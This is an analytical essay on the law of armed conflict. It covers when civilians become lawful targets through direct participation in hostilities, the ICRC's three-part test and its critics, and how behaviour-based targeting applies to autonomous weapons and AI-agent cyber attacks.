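# Inferring who is a permissible target from observed behaviour instead of identity

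## Who may be attacked in war, and when does conduct decide it?

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, permits attacks on some people and forbids attacks on everyone else. Where both armies wear uniforms, a soldier can usually see which group a person belongs to. In many conflicts since the Second World War, one side has worn no uniform, and its enemies have had to infer who is a fighter from behaviour, such as carrying a weapon, visiting a certain house or digging beside a road. IHL allows this to some extent, because a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses protection from attack for as long as that participation lasts. Lawyers have argued for decades over what counts as direct participation, how long it lasts and how sure an attacker must be. These questions have become more pressing as armed forces hand parts of the inference to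 software.

*Military Moves High-Tech Tools to Afghanistan*, a news brief from OODA Loop, describes pictures that an American drone transmitted from Afghanistan's Khost province at 9:45 on a Saturday evening. They showed three people, one of whom was digging in a roadway, "apparently to plant an improvised explosive device" (a home-made bomb). Such pictures show a drone operator the place, the time, a person's posture and perhaps a tool, but not the person's name or purpose. The case for an attack therefore rests on the inference that the person digging is planting a bomb.

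Soldiers sometimes mistake a farmer at work for an insurgent planting a bomb. *In Search of Answers* (Mahanty, 2020) describes the killing of Naiz Mohamed, who was digging with his son along a road in Paktika province on the morning of 15 June 2008. At 8:00 an American company commander authorised warning shots, but father and son went on digging. At 8:02 the commander ordered the squad to fire at them, and a minute later Mohamed was dead. It was daylight and the soldiers were on the ground with rifles, but four of them had looked through several scopes and could not see the irrigation trench that the two were repairing. The Army's investigator wrote that the work resembled "an IED emplacement profile". The senior officer who reviewed the case concluded instead that an enemy would probably have reacted to the warning shots. A commentator on the blog Duck of Minerva mentions a number of similar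 cases in which soldiers shot farmers who were digging late at night, taking them for insurgents with a bomb.

### Status and conduct

These soldiers had to apply the rule of distinction, which allows a party to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians as such. The standard treaty statement of the rule is Article 48 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, which supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949 for wars between states. The United States, whose wars supply much of the evidence on this subject, never ratified the Protocol, but it accepts distinction as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

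One of the two ways a person can become a lawful target is by status. Under Article 43 of the Protocol, a combatant is a member of the armed forces of a party to the conflict, other than medical personnel and chaplains, and has the right to take a direct part in hostilities. Combatants may be attacked because they belong to the armed forces, whatever they are doing, so a soldier asleep in barracks and an army cook are both lawful targets. They can no longer be attacked on this basis once they leave active duty and return to civilian life.

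Article 50 defines civilians as everyone who does not belong to the armed forces or to one rare category, the inhabitants of an invaded territory who spontaneously take up arms against the invader. Under the same article, if there is doubt whether someone like the man by the road is a civilian, the attacker must treat him as one. A civilian population also keeps its civilian character when some fighters live among it, so a village does not become a target because a few insurgents sleep there.

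Civilians can also become permissible targets through their conduct. Article 51(3) protects them from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The idea predates the Protocol and comes from Article 3 common to all four Geneva Conventions, which covers civil wars and other conflicts that are not between states. It requires humane treatment for people who take no active part in the fighting. The Conventions and Protocols do not define what taking part means. The most influential attempt at a definition is *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009), which states the position of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a mandate from states to promote IHL. Its three-part test covers harm, causation and connection to the conflict. The guidance followed five meetings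 of experts between 2003 and 2008, but it is not binding, and the experts did not agree on all of it.

A civilian who fights does not gain the rights of a soldier. The law of war entitles a combatant to shoot an enemy soldier in battle, but a farmer who does the same may be attacked while doing so and, if captured, may be tried for it under domestic law.

Conduct can also stop a person from being a lawful target. Article 41 prohibits attacking anyone who is hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, wounds, sickness or capture, as long as that person abstains from hostile acts and does not try to escape. The protection covers anyone whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as hors de combat. An attacker therefore still has to watch what a person does, even when a uniform has settled that person's status.

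### Why identity often fails as a guide

Article 44 of the Protocol obliges combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians while they attack or prepare to attack. As a concession to guerrilla war, a fighter who cannot do this because of the nature of the hostilities keeps combatant status by carrying arms openly during each engagement, and while visible to the enemy on the way to one. A fighter who ignores the rule may lose the right to prisoner-of-war status, but does not become a civilian. Melzer points out that any other reading would give irregular forces better protection than regular ones merely because they hide among the population. An observer can therefore infer almost nothing about a person's legal status from the lack of a uniform, since most people without one are civilians but some are lawful targets.

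The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan show how much armed forces rely on uniforms to identify the enemy. In Iraq in 2003 US forces mostly fought an army that was recognisable by its dress and equipment and generally stayed away from civilian areas, although the Fedayeen Saddam, an irregular force, fought without uniforms. In Afghanistan the enemy wore no uniforms. According to *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a paper from Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, the lessons-learned division of the US Joint Staff, American forces there came to rely more on self-defence, firing at people whose acts or intentions seemed hostile. On 1 July 2002 an American gunship attacked a wedding party at Deh Rawud after the crew had seen gunfire from the ground.

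Self-defence of this kind uses a different test from Article 51(3). American rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may fire, define hostile intent as "the threat of imminent use of force", and a soldier who perceives such a threat may shoot without first deciding whether the person is a combatant or a civilian. Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016), which draws on dozens of interviews with soldiers and other experts, found the definition too vague to guide decisions under pressure. Both tests share a weakness because each requires a soldier to interpret a stranger's behaviour. An Army handbook that the clinic cites says the enemy and the population in Afghanistan "dress alike and often act alike".

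Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis identified misidentification, meaning an attack on civilians in the belief that they were the enemy, as the primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, attributed to it about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused there, and gave the example of girls cutting grass with sickles whom observers mistook for men. The two findings are not fully independent, because Larry Lewis, who wrote the Joint Staff's paper, was CNA's representative there. But both come from inside the American military establishment, which had no interest in exaggerating the problem.

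Knowing names would help less than one might expect, because insurgent groups, unlike states, have every reason not to keep lists of their fighters. Melzer accepts that membership of irregular forces can be reliably determined only from the function a person performs. Learning that the man by the road is called Naiz Mohamed helps only someone who already has information about him. That information comes from intelligence work, and *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* warns that vague or wrong analysis, together with common cognitive biases, can give commanders unjustified confidence in an identification.

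Distance makes these problems worse. A camera several kilometres away may show that a person is holding something long without showing whether it is a rifle or a hoe. Better optics reduce that error, and the Joint Staff's paper recommends them, but they cannot show which organisation a man belongs to or why he is digging.

### Who, what kind, and doing what

Much confusion in this field comes from failing to distinguish who an observed person is, what category they belong to, and what they are doing now. Mohamed was a civilian from Paktika who was mending a trench. The company commander knew neither his identity nor his category, and acted solely on a mistaken judgement about his conduct.

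A person's identity, category and present conduct are separate questions, and answering one need not settle the others. A man firing at a patrol is a lawful target even if nobody knows who he is or whether he belongs to any group. Knowing an enemy general's identity and rank does not make him a lawful target while he lies unconscious in a field hospital. Category, not present conduct, decides whether a sleeping soldier may be attacked, while the reverse is true for a civilian who has picked up a rifle.

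Inferring a person's legal category from his conduct needs the most care. Suppose the man by the road really is burying a bomb. If this is the one hostile act of his life, he is a civilian who has temporarily lost his protection from attack. But he may do it every week for an armed group. In the ICRC's reading, he then has a continuous combat function, a lasting fighting role in an organised armed group, and is not a civilian for as long as he keeps that role. An attacker could lawfully strike him even when he is not fighting. Film of the digging would look the same in both cases. Because irregular groups issue no uniforms, behaviour has to serve both as evidence of membership and as a ground for attack in itself. An observer who confuses the two uses can wrongly treat someone as a lawful target indefinitely because of a single act.

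### When a machine does the matching

Two kinds of technology are now used in these judgements. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. For example, after a sailor switches a warship's close-in gun to automatic, it detects incoming missiles and fires at them. A decision-support system is software that recommends or ranks targets while a human decides on the attack. Such a program might search a night's drone video for people digging near roads and show an analyst the clips in order of suspicion. The human decision protects the person filmed only if the analyst does more than approve the list, and the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI lists over-reliance on such outputs among the main risks.

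Autonomous weapons depend on a target profile, the stored set of characteristics that a weapon or program matches against what its sensors detect. For an anti-tank weapon, the profile might be the heat signature of a particular model of tank. The person who activates the weapon chooses the profile, the area and the time, but does not choose, and probably will not know, which object will set off the strike.

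So far, armed forces have mostly used autonomous weapons against objects rather than people. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper published in October 2025 and reissued in March 2026, lists missiles, radars and warships as typical targets, generally in places without civilians and often with a human supervisor who can intervene. The paper also notes that militaries are widening the range of targets and situations. Landmines are the main exception to the pattern. They count as autonomous weapons under the ICRC's definition, and the target profile that triggers one may be no more than the pressure of a foot. Many states banned anti-personnel mines because of the harm that mines did to civilians.

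People are a different case because they can go from lawful target to protected within seconds, and the sign of the change may be slight. Whoever activates an autonomous weapon must be satisfied beforehand that every strike it may carry out will be lawful. That is feasible for a warship, which will still be a warship an hour later. It is harder for a pickup truck, which may carry soldiers in the morning and a fleeing family in the afternoon. With people, even telling whether someone is surrendering can be difficult. In the ICRC's example, a soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may look to a sensor much like one who is about to shoulder the rifle and shoot. The ICRC doubts that any target profile could cover all the ways people show they are out of the fight, and it has proposed a treaty ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

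*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a December 2025 article, disputes this reasoning. It argues that distinction governs how people use weapons and does not require a weapon to read minds. Soldiers who surrender must show the intention clearly, for example by raising their hands or a white flag, and machines can learn to recognise such signals, as they can learn to recognise a uniform. On this view, a commander who sends an autonomous weapon against uniformed troops, far from any civilians, may be well within the law.

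The reply is persuasive for wars between regular armies, but much less so for the man by the road. He wears nothing a machine could use to identify him as a fighter. Unlike a soldier trying to surrender, who has every reason to signal clearly, a bomb-layer benefits from looking like a farmer. For this reason, the same article separately discusses conflicts in which fighters are hard to tell from civilians. The problem also applies to decision-support software, because its recommendations are not limited to ships and radars.

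It is hard to judge from behaviour whether someone may lawfully be attacked, for four reasons. First, behaviour is ambiguous, since someone digging beside a road may be burying a bomb or clearing a ditch. Second, behaviour changes, so a judgement that was correct at nine o'clock may be false by ten, when the man has gone home. Third, even a fairly accurate method of spotting bomb-layers will misidentify many farmers if nearly everyone who digs near a road is a farmer. Fourth, fighters learn what their enemy watches for and stop doing it, or arrange for someone else to be seen doing it.

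## Which acts make a civilian a lawful target?

Nobody in this debate doubts that a civilian who buries a bomb on an enemy patrol's route takes a direct part in hostilities. The disagreement is about the people who bought the components, assembled the device, drove it to the road, kept watch or cooked his dinner. All of them helped, and some may have been indispensable. If all of them lose protection from attack, so does much of the population of any country at war, because farmers feed armies and taxpayers pay for them. But if only the man who buries the bomb loses protection, soldiers must spare people who may do more than he does to get them killed.

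### From lists of examples to a test

*Deconstructing Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Schmitt, 2010) uses military manuals and court judgments to show that, until 2009, lawyers mostly answered this question with examples. Under the British manual, civilians who man an anti-aircraft gun take a direct part in hostilities, while those who work in munitions factories or drive military transport do not. In 2008, in the case of Pavle Strugar, a Yugoslav general, the appeals chamber of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia compiled two long lists, one of acts that count as direct participation and one of acts that do not. The first includes transporting weapons close to combat and the second includes transporting arms and munitions, but the lists don't specify how close to combat the transport must be.

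In 2003 the ICRC and the TMC Asser Institute, a research centre in The Hague, sought a firmer answer by bringing together 40 to 50 legal experts from armed forces, governments, universities and other organisations, all speaking in a private capacity. Schmitt, an American professor of international law who took part, recalls that the group also began with examples. The experts quickly agreed that sabotage and capturing enemy soldiers made a civilian a lawful target and that working in a canteen did not. They disagreed about a civilian who drives an ammunition truck in a combat zone. The truck was clearly a military target, but some experts thought that soldiers could also attack the driver, even away from the truck, while others thought that the driver kept full civilian protection.

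The experts then looked for criteria and rejected several. They found intent too hard to judge in battle. Closeness to the front made little sense when weapons could strike from another country, and a test of military command over the civilian would have missed people who acted alone. More of the experts favoured asking how critical an act was to the direct application of violence, though some were not satisfied with this test. Under it, preparing an aircraft for a particular combat mission would count, but routine maintenance at a depot would not.

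At the 2005 meeting, the organisers offered to draft a longer document. According to the ICRC's report (2005), participants expected an "interpretive guidance" to be more useful in operations than an abstract definition with a few examples. Melzer, the ICRC legal adviser who had run the process since 2004, wrote the document.

In a second article, *The Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2010), Schmitt reports that he and other participants withdrew their names after reading the final draft, and that the ICRC took the unusual step of publishing without a list of experts. The ICRC's Assembly adopted Melzer's text on 26 February 2009. The text is not binding, so it can affect what armed forces do only if they choose to adopt it.

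### The three criteria

An act amounts to direct participation under the Guidance only if it satisfies three criteria together: threshold of harm, direct causation and belligerent nexus.

To reach the threshold of harm, an act must be likely either to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people or destroy objects that the law protects from direct attack. The harm need only be likely, so a civilian who shoots at a soldier and misses has still taken part. Military harm has no minimum size and need not involve violence. Melzer includes clearing the enemy's mines, tapping the telephones of its high command, and guarding captured soldiers to stop their comrades from freeing them. The experts also discussed a woman who repeatedly peeked into a building where troops had taken cover and told their attackers where they were. Refusing to act as an informer does not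 count, because failing to help an army is different from harming it.

Harm to civilians has to be graver than military harm to reach the threshold. A sniper who fires at civilians reaches it, but someone who cuts off a town's water or deports its people does not, unless the act also has military effects. Schmitt sees no good reason for this limit, since deportation may be what a party is fighting to achieve, and hostage-takers often demand the release of prisoners or the withdrawal of troops.

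Direct causation requires a direct link between the act and the likely harm. Melzer takes this to mean that the act must cause the harm "in one causal step". Conduct that only builds up or maintains a party's capacity to do harm is indirect participation, and a civilian who engages in it remains protected from attack. Financing a war, designing or manufacturing weapons, and training recruits normally count as indirect participation.

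Whether an act counts as direct participation does not depend on whether it was indispensable. An army cannot fight without food, but the people who supply it remain protected, while one of several lookouts at an ambush takes a direct part even if the others could have managed alone. An unbroken chain of events from the act to the harm is also not enough. Assembling a bomb in a workshop may lead without interruption to an explosion, but in Melzer's view only planting or detonating the bomb directly causes the harm. An act can still cause harm directly when the harm occurs much later or far away. Someone who lays a mine today directly causes the death of the soldier who steps on it next month.

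An act that does not cause the harm in one step also meets the criterion if it is an integral part of "a concrete and coordinated tactical operation" that directly causes the harm. Without this provision, the one-step rule would exempt most of the people who carry out a modern attack. A drone strike, for example, may involve a pilot at a remote console, someone marking the target, aircrews collecting data, radio operators and a commander, few of whom cause the harm by themselves. Teaching someone to carry out one predetermined attack counts as part of that attack, but teaching recruits to shoot only builds capacity.

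Belligerent nexus, the least disputed of the criteria, means that the act must be specifically designed to cause the required harm in support of one party to the conflict and to the detriment of another. This excludes someone who steals army property for private gain.

### Trucks, food and human shields

Melzer applied the test to the case of the ammunition truck, on which the experts had disagreed. A civilian who delivers ammunition to an active firing position at the front is almost certainly taking a direct part in hostilities, because the delivery is an integral part of the fighting there. Driving the same ammunition from a factory to a port, for shipment to a storehouse in the conflict zone, is not direct participation, because no specific operation yet depends on the trip.

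An enemy may attack the truck on either journey. On the way to the port, the attacker must count the driver's probable death under the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. At the front, the driver's death no longer counts, and soldiers may aim at the driver as well as the truck.

Many real journeys fall between these two. In 2007 an American military commission found that Salim Hamdan had taken a direct part in hostilities. Afghan militia forces had caught him in November 2001 with two surface-to-air missiles in his vehicle, then handed him over to the US military. As Schmitt quotes the ruling, the commission relied on his earlier deliveries to Taliban and al-Qaeda fighters, the missiles in his vehicle and his driving towards a battle already under way. It also noted that only the United States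 and its allies had aircraft for the missiles to hit. Melzer cites the ruling as similar to his own reasoning, although the commission based its finding on the combination of circumstances.

Under the Guidance, civilians who cook or deliver food for fighters do not become lawful targets by doing so, even if they work at the same place and time as the fighting, because their contribution to the harm is indirect. If two civilian trucks pull up at the same trench, one with shells and the other with bread, only the driver with the shells has become a lawful target. A pilot overhead would have to know what each truck was carrying to tell which driver was a lawful target.

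Voluntary human shields are civilians who choose to stand between an attacker and a military target. In street fighting, they can be a physical obstacle. The experts discussed a woman whose billowing robe hid two fighters as they shot from behind her. Someone who obstructs soldiers in this way may directly cause military harm and so lose protection from attack.

By contrast, Melzer concludes that civilians who gather at a target to prevent an air strike may not themselves be targeted. They can obstruct the strike legally rather than physically, by raising the expected number of civilian deaths until the strike becomes disproportionate. Melzer reasons that this works only because attackers recognise them as protected civilians. They still run a greater risk of dying in a lawful attack on the target.

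Schmitt thinks this is backwards, because the shields who keep their protection under the Guidance may hinder an attack more than those who lose it. Soldiers may be able to move a crowd off a bridge, whereas enough volunteers around a target could make bombing it unlawful. Israel's Supreme Court held in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings that people who act as shields freely and out of support for a terrorist organisation take a direct part in hostilities. The US Navy's handbook on the law of war allows commanders to treat voluntary shields the same way and to leave them out of the proportionality calculation. That weakens Melzer's argument, which depends on attackers recognising all such people as protected. Schmitt's position is also hard to apply in practice, since a pilot can rarely tell volunteers from people whom an armed group has forced to stay, and most of the experts agreed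 that forced shields keep their protection.

### What the critics wanted instead

In 2010 the *New York University Journal of International Law and Politics* published four critiques by people who had taken part in the expert process. Schmitt wrote about the three criteria, Kenneth Watkin about armed groups, Bill Boothby about how long participation lasts, and W. Hays Parks about limits on the use of force.

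Schmitt thought the criteria were the best part of the Guidance and that their faults lay mainly at the margins, where they protected too many people. He wanted acts that benefit one side to count as well as acts that harm the other. When civilians repair a bombed runway at a forward airfield, for example, the clearest effect is to strengthen their own side, and the harm to the enemy comes later. He also wanted to drop the one-step rule. He argued that gathering tactical intelligence on the battlefield is undeniably direct participation, even though others may have to combine, analyse and pass on the information before anyone can use it.

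Schmitt would drop the one-step rule and ask only whether an act is an integral part of the conduct that causes the military harm or benefit, regardless of whether a group or one person carries it out. Most importantly, this test would cover people who assemble improvised bombs. Few states, he wrote, would hesitate to attack someone who was building one. Bomb-layers work in secret, so an attack on the workshop may be the last chance to prevent the explosion. The experts had split on this, and nearly all those with military experience, or from governments then at war, shared his view. He distinguished the assembler from a worker in a distant munitions factory, who does not know where, when or how the munitions will be used. By the same reasoning, his test would cover a person who teaches recruits to use suicide vests, because bombers usually receive that training only shortly before they attack.

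The case is strongest when an army knows that a particular bomb is meant for use nearby and soon. Without that knowledge, it is hard to say why the assembler differs from the factory worker. The disagreement also matters less in practice than it may seem, because a bomb workshop is itself a military objective. An army can attack it under either view, provided the expected civilian harm is not excessive. The two sides disagree about whether the assembler's death counts as civilian harm and whether soldiers may target the assembler individually.

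Watkin, a Canadian brigadier-general and military lawyer, objected in *Opportunity Lost* (2010) that an enemy may attack an army's cooks and supply clerks at any time, while people who do the same work for an armed group remain civilians under the ICRC's test because their role does not involve combat. He would have counted people in these support roles as members of the group. Krebsbach, a lawyer in the US Marine Corps, takes up this objection in *Totality of the Circumstances* (2017), arguing that the ICRC's approach lets people do a soldier's work for an armed group without facing the same risk.

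The Lieber Institute's *Hays Parks and Direct Participation in Hostilities* describes a 1999 memorandum in which Parks, who advised the US Army on the law of war, considered whether an enemy could lawfully attack civilian contractors. He thought that those who collected rubbish or supplied water on a base were clearly not taking an active part in hostilities. A civilian who came to the war zone to operate or support a weapon system might be a lawful target because of the importance of the work, which Parks would usually judge from the attacker's point of view.

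A test of importance explains why scouts are targets, but it can also make targets of people far from the battlefield. The experts generally regarded civilian scientists as protected, though some were unsure about extreme cases such as the nuclear weapons experts of the Second World War, whose knowledge might have decided the outcome. Under Parks's approach, such a scientist would be an obvious candidate for attack, however many steps separated the research from the bomb.

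Parks's article in the symposium criticized a different part of the Guidance, which limits the force soldiers may use, even against a lawful target, to what is actually necessary. He argued that status or conduct alone justifies an attack and that the limit belonged to policing. Drawing on his knowledge of wounds and ballistics, he added that soldiers who hesitated to use overwhelming force would die.

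### Melzer's reply

Melzer answered all four critics in the same volume with *Keeping the Balance Between Military Necessity and Humanity* (2010). He defended the Guidance as a compromise between these two principles and kept its criteria.

His position on harm and benefit follows from the meaning of hostilities, which the Guidance defines as the parties' use of means and methods of injuring the enemy. A person who only makes one side stronger has not yet injured the other. If benefit were enough, farmers and bankers would meet the first criterion, and only the causation requirement would protect them. Schmitt accepts this and thinks that requirement is sufficient. But he also wants to loosen it, so his two proposals together would protect civilians less than either would alone.

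The existing text already gives the result Schmitt wants for some of his examples. Melzer classes airport repair as general war effort only when it is done outside concrete military operations, so repairing a runway for a particular sortie could already qualify as direct participation in hostilities. He also lists analysing tactical intelligence and transmitting it to attacking forces as integral parts of an attack. The integral-part rule therefore covers such work, although the critics are right that "one causal step" describes it poorly.

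The Guidance responds to Watkin's complaint about inequality with a different comparison. States also rely on civilian contractors and employees to feed, supply and maintain their forces, and those people remain civilians. On this view, a villager who cooks for insurgents is more like a contractor in an army canteen than a soldier in the catering corps. The comparison works for a hired cook but is less convincing for someone who lives with the group, obeys its commanders and has no other occupation.

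Experts disagree about whether a civilian who assembles bombs may be targeted. The Guidance treats assembly as indirect participation, but Melzer records in a footnote that the experts were divided over whether it could become preparation for a concrete operation.

### A fixed test or all the circumstances

The United States has generally preferred to judge case by case. The Navy's 2007 handbook, which Schmitt quotes, requires an honest determination based on a person's behaviour, location, attire and other available information, but gives no criteria for making it. Under the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* (2015), civilians can become lawful targets through acts that "effectively and substantially contribute" to an adversary's ability to conduct or sustain combat operations. The manual lists several considerations, including the activity's military significance and its connection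 to the hostilities, but none is decisive.

Krebsbach favours this approach and proposes asking whether one would ordinarily expect a member of a state's armed forces to do what the person is doing. He concedes that the word "sustain" needs a limit, because much civilian work sustains an army. His test does not supply an obvious limit, since armies employ soldiers to cook, drive, repair and keep accounts.

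A fixed test is useful because people can apply it before anyone fires. A commander can put it into orders, and an investigator can later check whether the troops followed them. A villager can learn that carrying shells to a firing position will make him a target and that carrying bread there will not, even if carrying bread is almost as dangerous.

An armed group that knows the Guidance could give all its bomb-making to people who never plant a bomb, or have civilians carry its ammunition to a house just short of the front, where fighters collect it. Each helper would remain protected from attack, and the group would lose little of its strength. Krebsbach's worry about people using the law as a shield concerns this kind of arrangement.

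Weighing all the circumstances makes such arrangements harder to exploit, as Hamdan's case shows. His past deliveries and the direction of his journey counted against him, and no rearrangement of tasks would have hidden them. But the commission had time to deliberate, and Hamdan was already in custody. A driver on the same road cannot find out beforehand which facts an enemy officer will consider or how much weight the officer will give each one, and two careful officers may judge the same driver differently. If the standard is an honest determination, an investigator may also struggle to show that either officer was wrong.

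Schmitt argues that counting doubtful acts as direct participation in hostilities will protect civilians in the long run by giving them a reason to stay away from the fighting. That can work only if civilians know which acts to avoid, which is an argument for a clear rule, even a broad one.

The two approaches differ less in practice than in principle. Someone applying the Guidance must still decide what counts as "integral" or "concrete", and Melzer warns that his examples cannot replace an assessment of the actual situation. According to the Lieber Institute's article, scholars use most of the Guidance as a reference point but have not settled whether the standard should be determinate or flexible.

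### A civilian who launches an autonomous cyber attack

Software that plans its own operations makes the causation criterion harder to apply in a new way. In February 2022 Ukraine's government called for volunteers to join what became the IT Army, a group of civilian hackers whose online channel reached about 300,000 subscribers within weeks. Saito, Godsoe and Phan imagine three such hackers in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (June 2026). They assume that each hacker means to help one side and that the harm is serious enough, so only causation is in question.

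One volunteer uses a language model to help write an attack program, then launches it against Russian military infrastructure. Another runs an AI agent that finds ways into a network, and approves each step before the agent takes it. Under the Guidance, both volunteers cause the harm directly. A third tells a team of AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses in the network of a Russian military logistics provider, then leaves them to work unsupervised. Over hours or days, the agents choose which machines to attack, write the code and adapt to the defences. According to the paper, there is no known documented case of civilian hackers doing this in the war, but the technical barrier is low.

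Saito and colleagues conclude that a hacker who launches the software and walks away has participated only indirectly, because many steps separate the launch from the harm and the software made the decisions in between. A mine also acts after its user has left, but the person who laid it had already settled how its victims would be selected. In their reading, the integral-part rule does not make the hacker's participation direct either, because it joins the acts of several people in a planned operation, whereas the hacker acted alone and the plan did not exist at the launch. The hacker therefore keeps the same protection as a weapons scientist, even though the hacker set out to damage a chosen military target and succeeded. Saito and colleagues regard this result as contrary to the purpose of the law.

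They trace the problem to how much the hacker decides in advance, and propose a five-level scale. At the first level, the hacker specifies the target, the method and every step. At the fifth, the hacker states only an objective and the software chooses the rest. They think the existing test works well at the first two levels, is open to dispute at the third and fourth, and fails at the fifth.

The conclusion depends on a strict reading of the Guidance. Melzer says that computer network attacks can cause harm directly from a distance, and he judges causation by the harm one can reasonably expect from an act. A lawyer could treat the agents as the hacker's weapon and the launch as the attack. The hacker in the example has also named the organisation to attack, which arguably belongs at the fourth level, where the authors think classification is still possible. Schmitt's version of the integral-part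 test expressly covers operations by one individual, so it would probably apply to the launch, although Saito and colleagues say his approach also requires other people further down the chain.

If their reading is right, however, the fixed test gives hackers a reason to keep their instructions vague. A hacker who specifies every step of an attack becomes a lawful target, while one who gives the same agents a general goal stays protected, even if both attacks do the same damage. Both hackers would have the same status under a test that weighed purpose, target and expected harm.

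## Why can the same act be hostile or innocent?

Suppose a thief and a rebel each carry a crate of rifles out of an army depot. Each directly causes the army the same loss, so the tests for threshold of harm and direct causation give the same result for both. The belligerent nexus test distinguishes them, because only the rebel takes the rifles to help one side in the war against the other. The rebel is taking a direct part in hostilities, while the thief remains a protected civilian who has committed a crime. A guard who sees someone leave with a crate has to work out which of them it is.

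### Purpose without mind-reading

The criterion is based on how treaties describe fighting. The Hague Regulations refer to means of "injuring the enemy", and Additional Protocol I defines attacks as violence "against the adversary". Melzer concludes that an act belongs to the hostilities only if it is designed to support one party by harming another. For a war crimes conviction, the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda required only a looser link, between the act and the armed conflict as a whole. A camp guard who murders a detainee may be convicted under that test, but the murder does not by itself make the guard a lawful target. Civilians lose protection because military necessity requires it, and courts deal with their crimes.

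Melzer separates belligerent nexus from the state of mind of the person acting, although the word "designed" seems to refer to somebody's intentions. In his account, it concerns "the objective purpose of the act", which the plan of an operation expresses regardless of what each participant wants. His reason is practical. Almost all the experts agreed that soldiers cannot reliably read motives during an operation, so motives cannot guide a split-second decision. In 2005 they discussed civilians who seize military weapons, whether to sell them, fire them at the army or merely deprive the army of them. According to the ICRC's report of the meeting, a soldier sent to stop them could not be expected to "get into the heads" of the people involved.

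Two experts at that meeting still wanted intent to count. One argued that nobody should lose protection for an accidental act that soldiers misread. This expert accepted that a soldier who made a reasonable mistake would have a defence, but said the difficulty of knowing what people intend did not justify leaving intent out of the definition. Most of the others disagreed, because Article 51(3) does not mention intent and armed forces need rules they can apply.

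The question came up again a year later over the draft Guidance, which said that refugees who block a road while fleeing lack belligerent nexus, but that civilians who block the same road to hold up troops have it. *Fourth Expert Meeting on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2006) records that one expert thought this reintroduced intent under another name. The organisers agreed that the distinction was "delicate" and described belligerent nexus as an "objectivized" intent. The person who had to respond to the act would judge, from the information available at the time, whether it looked designed to support one party by harming another.

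This answer settles whose viewpoint counts but not what follows when appearances mislead. Suppose soldiers reasonably mistake a column of refugees for supporters of the insurgents. One could say that the refugees kept their protection and the soldiers made an excusable error, or that the refugees lost their protection because of how they looked. Some experts in 2005 came close to the second view, arguing that civilians who broke into a military compound to steal equipment would have to bear the consequences, whatever their motives, because they appeared to be acting against the military. Others replied that soldiers may not kill people on the assumption that they are "up to no good", and should capture them wherever possible to find out why they broke in.

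The first view fits the final text better. Melzer excludes theft for private use from direct participation, and he doesn't require that the thief be recognisable as one. He also tells soldiers to presume protection when in doubt, which makes sense only if there is a fact they can be unsure of. The choice between the views matters most after the shooting, because if appearance alone removed the refugees' protection, an investigator would have no mistake to record.

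Melzer's distinction between design and intent makes a soldier's task easier in some cases. A lookout at an ambush may care only about the pay, and a conscripted porter may hate the army whose shells he is carrying, but neither fact changes what the operation is for. In most cases, however, a similar difficulty remains. The guard at the depot no longer has to know what the person with the crate wants, but must still infer what the removal of the rifles is for, from much the same evidence. Schmitt accepts the distinction, yet he describes belligerent nexus in a footnote as the one element in which subjective intent appears.

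### Acts that look alike

Theft is a standard example. The ICRC's position paper on autonomous weapons describes a civilian who steals weapons from a military base, either for personal gain or to aid the enemy. The civilian's legal position depends on the motive, so the ICRC argues that nobody could reduce the judgement to values in a target profile. In 2005 one expert suggested avoiding the problem by holding that stealing equipment, unlike using it in the fighting, is never enough for direct participation in hostilities. Soldiers would then not need to infer the thief's motive, but civilians could empty an arsenal just before a battle without becoming lawful targets.

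When thousands of fleeing people fill the only route to a strategically important area, they may do serious military harm without intending it, but they remain protected. If civilians fill the same road to delay government troops and help insurgents withdraw, they are taking a direct part in hostilities. An observer might look for luggage, or notice whether people try to let the troops through, but neither sign is conclusive, and a single crowd may contain people of both kinds. The experts also discussed a boy who changes military police signs so that a convoy drives the wrong way. They thought this could be direct participation or merely a "childish trick", depending on the circumstances.

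When a civilian fires at soldiers, what the soldiers are doing matters as much as what the civilian is doing. A woman who shoots at soldiers to stop them from looting her house or raping someone in it is defending herself or others against violence that IHL prohibits. As long as she uses only necessary and proportionate force, her act has no belligerent nexus. If she fires from the same window to help the insurgents, she becomes a lawful target. Melzer points out that any other rule would be absurd, because soldiers who attacked her unlawfully would gain the right to kill her as soon as she resisted. But a second patrol would see only someone shooting at its comrades, and footage of the window would not show what had happened inside the house.

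Melzer allows a person's state of mind to matter in extreme cases, such as that of a driver who does not know that the vehicle contains a remote-controlled bomb. The operation has a belligerent nexus, but the driver remains protected, and an attacker must count the driver's expected death as civilian harm. A driver who knows about the bomb is a lawful target. Melzer explains the exception by saying that people in such circumstances are not performing an action in any meaningful sense. That describes someone whom a fighter holds in front of him as a shield, but it fits the driver badly, since the driver is steering, braking and choosing lanes. The two drivers' legal status differs only because of what they know, which is the kind of fact that the objective test was meant to avoid and that soldiers at a checkpoint cannot see.

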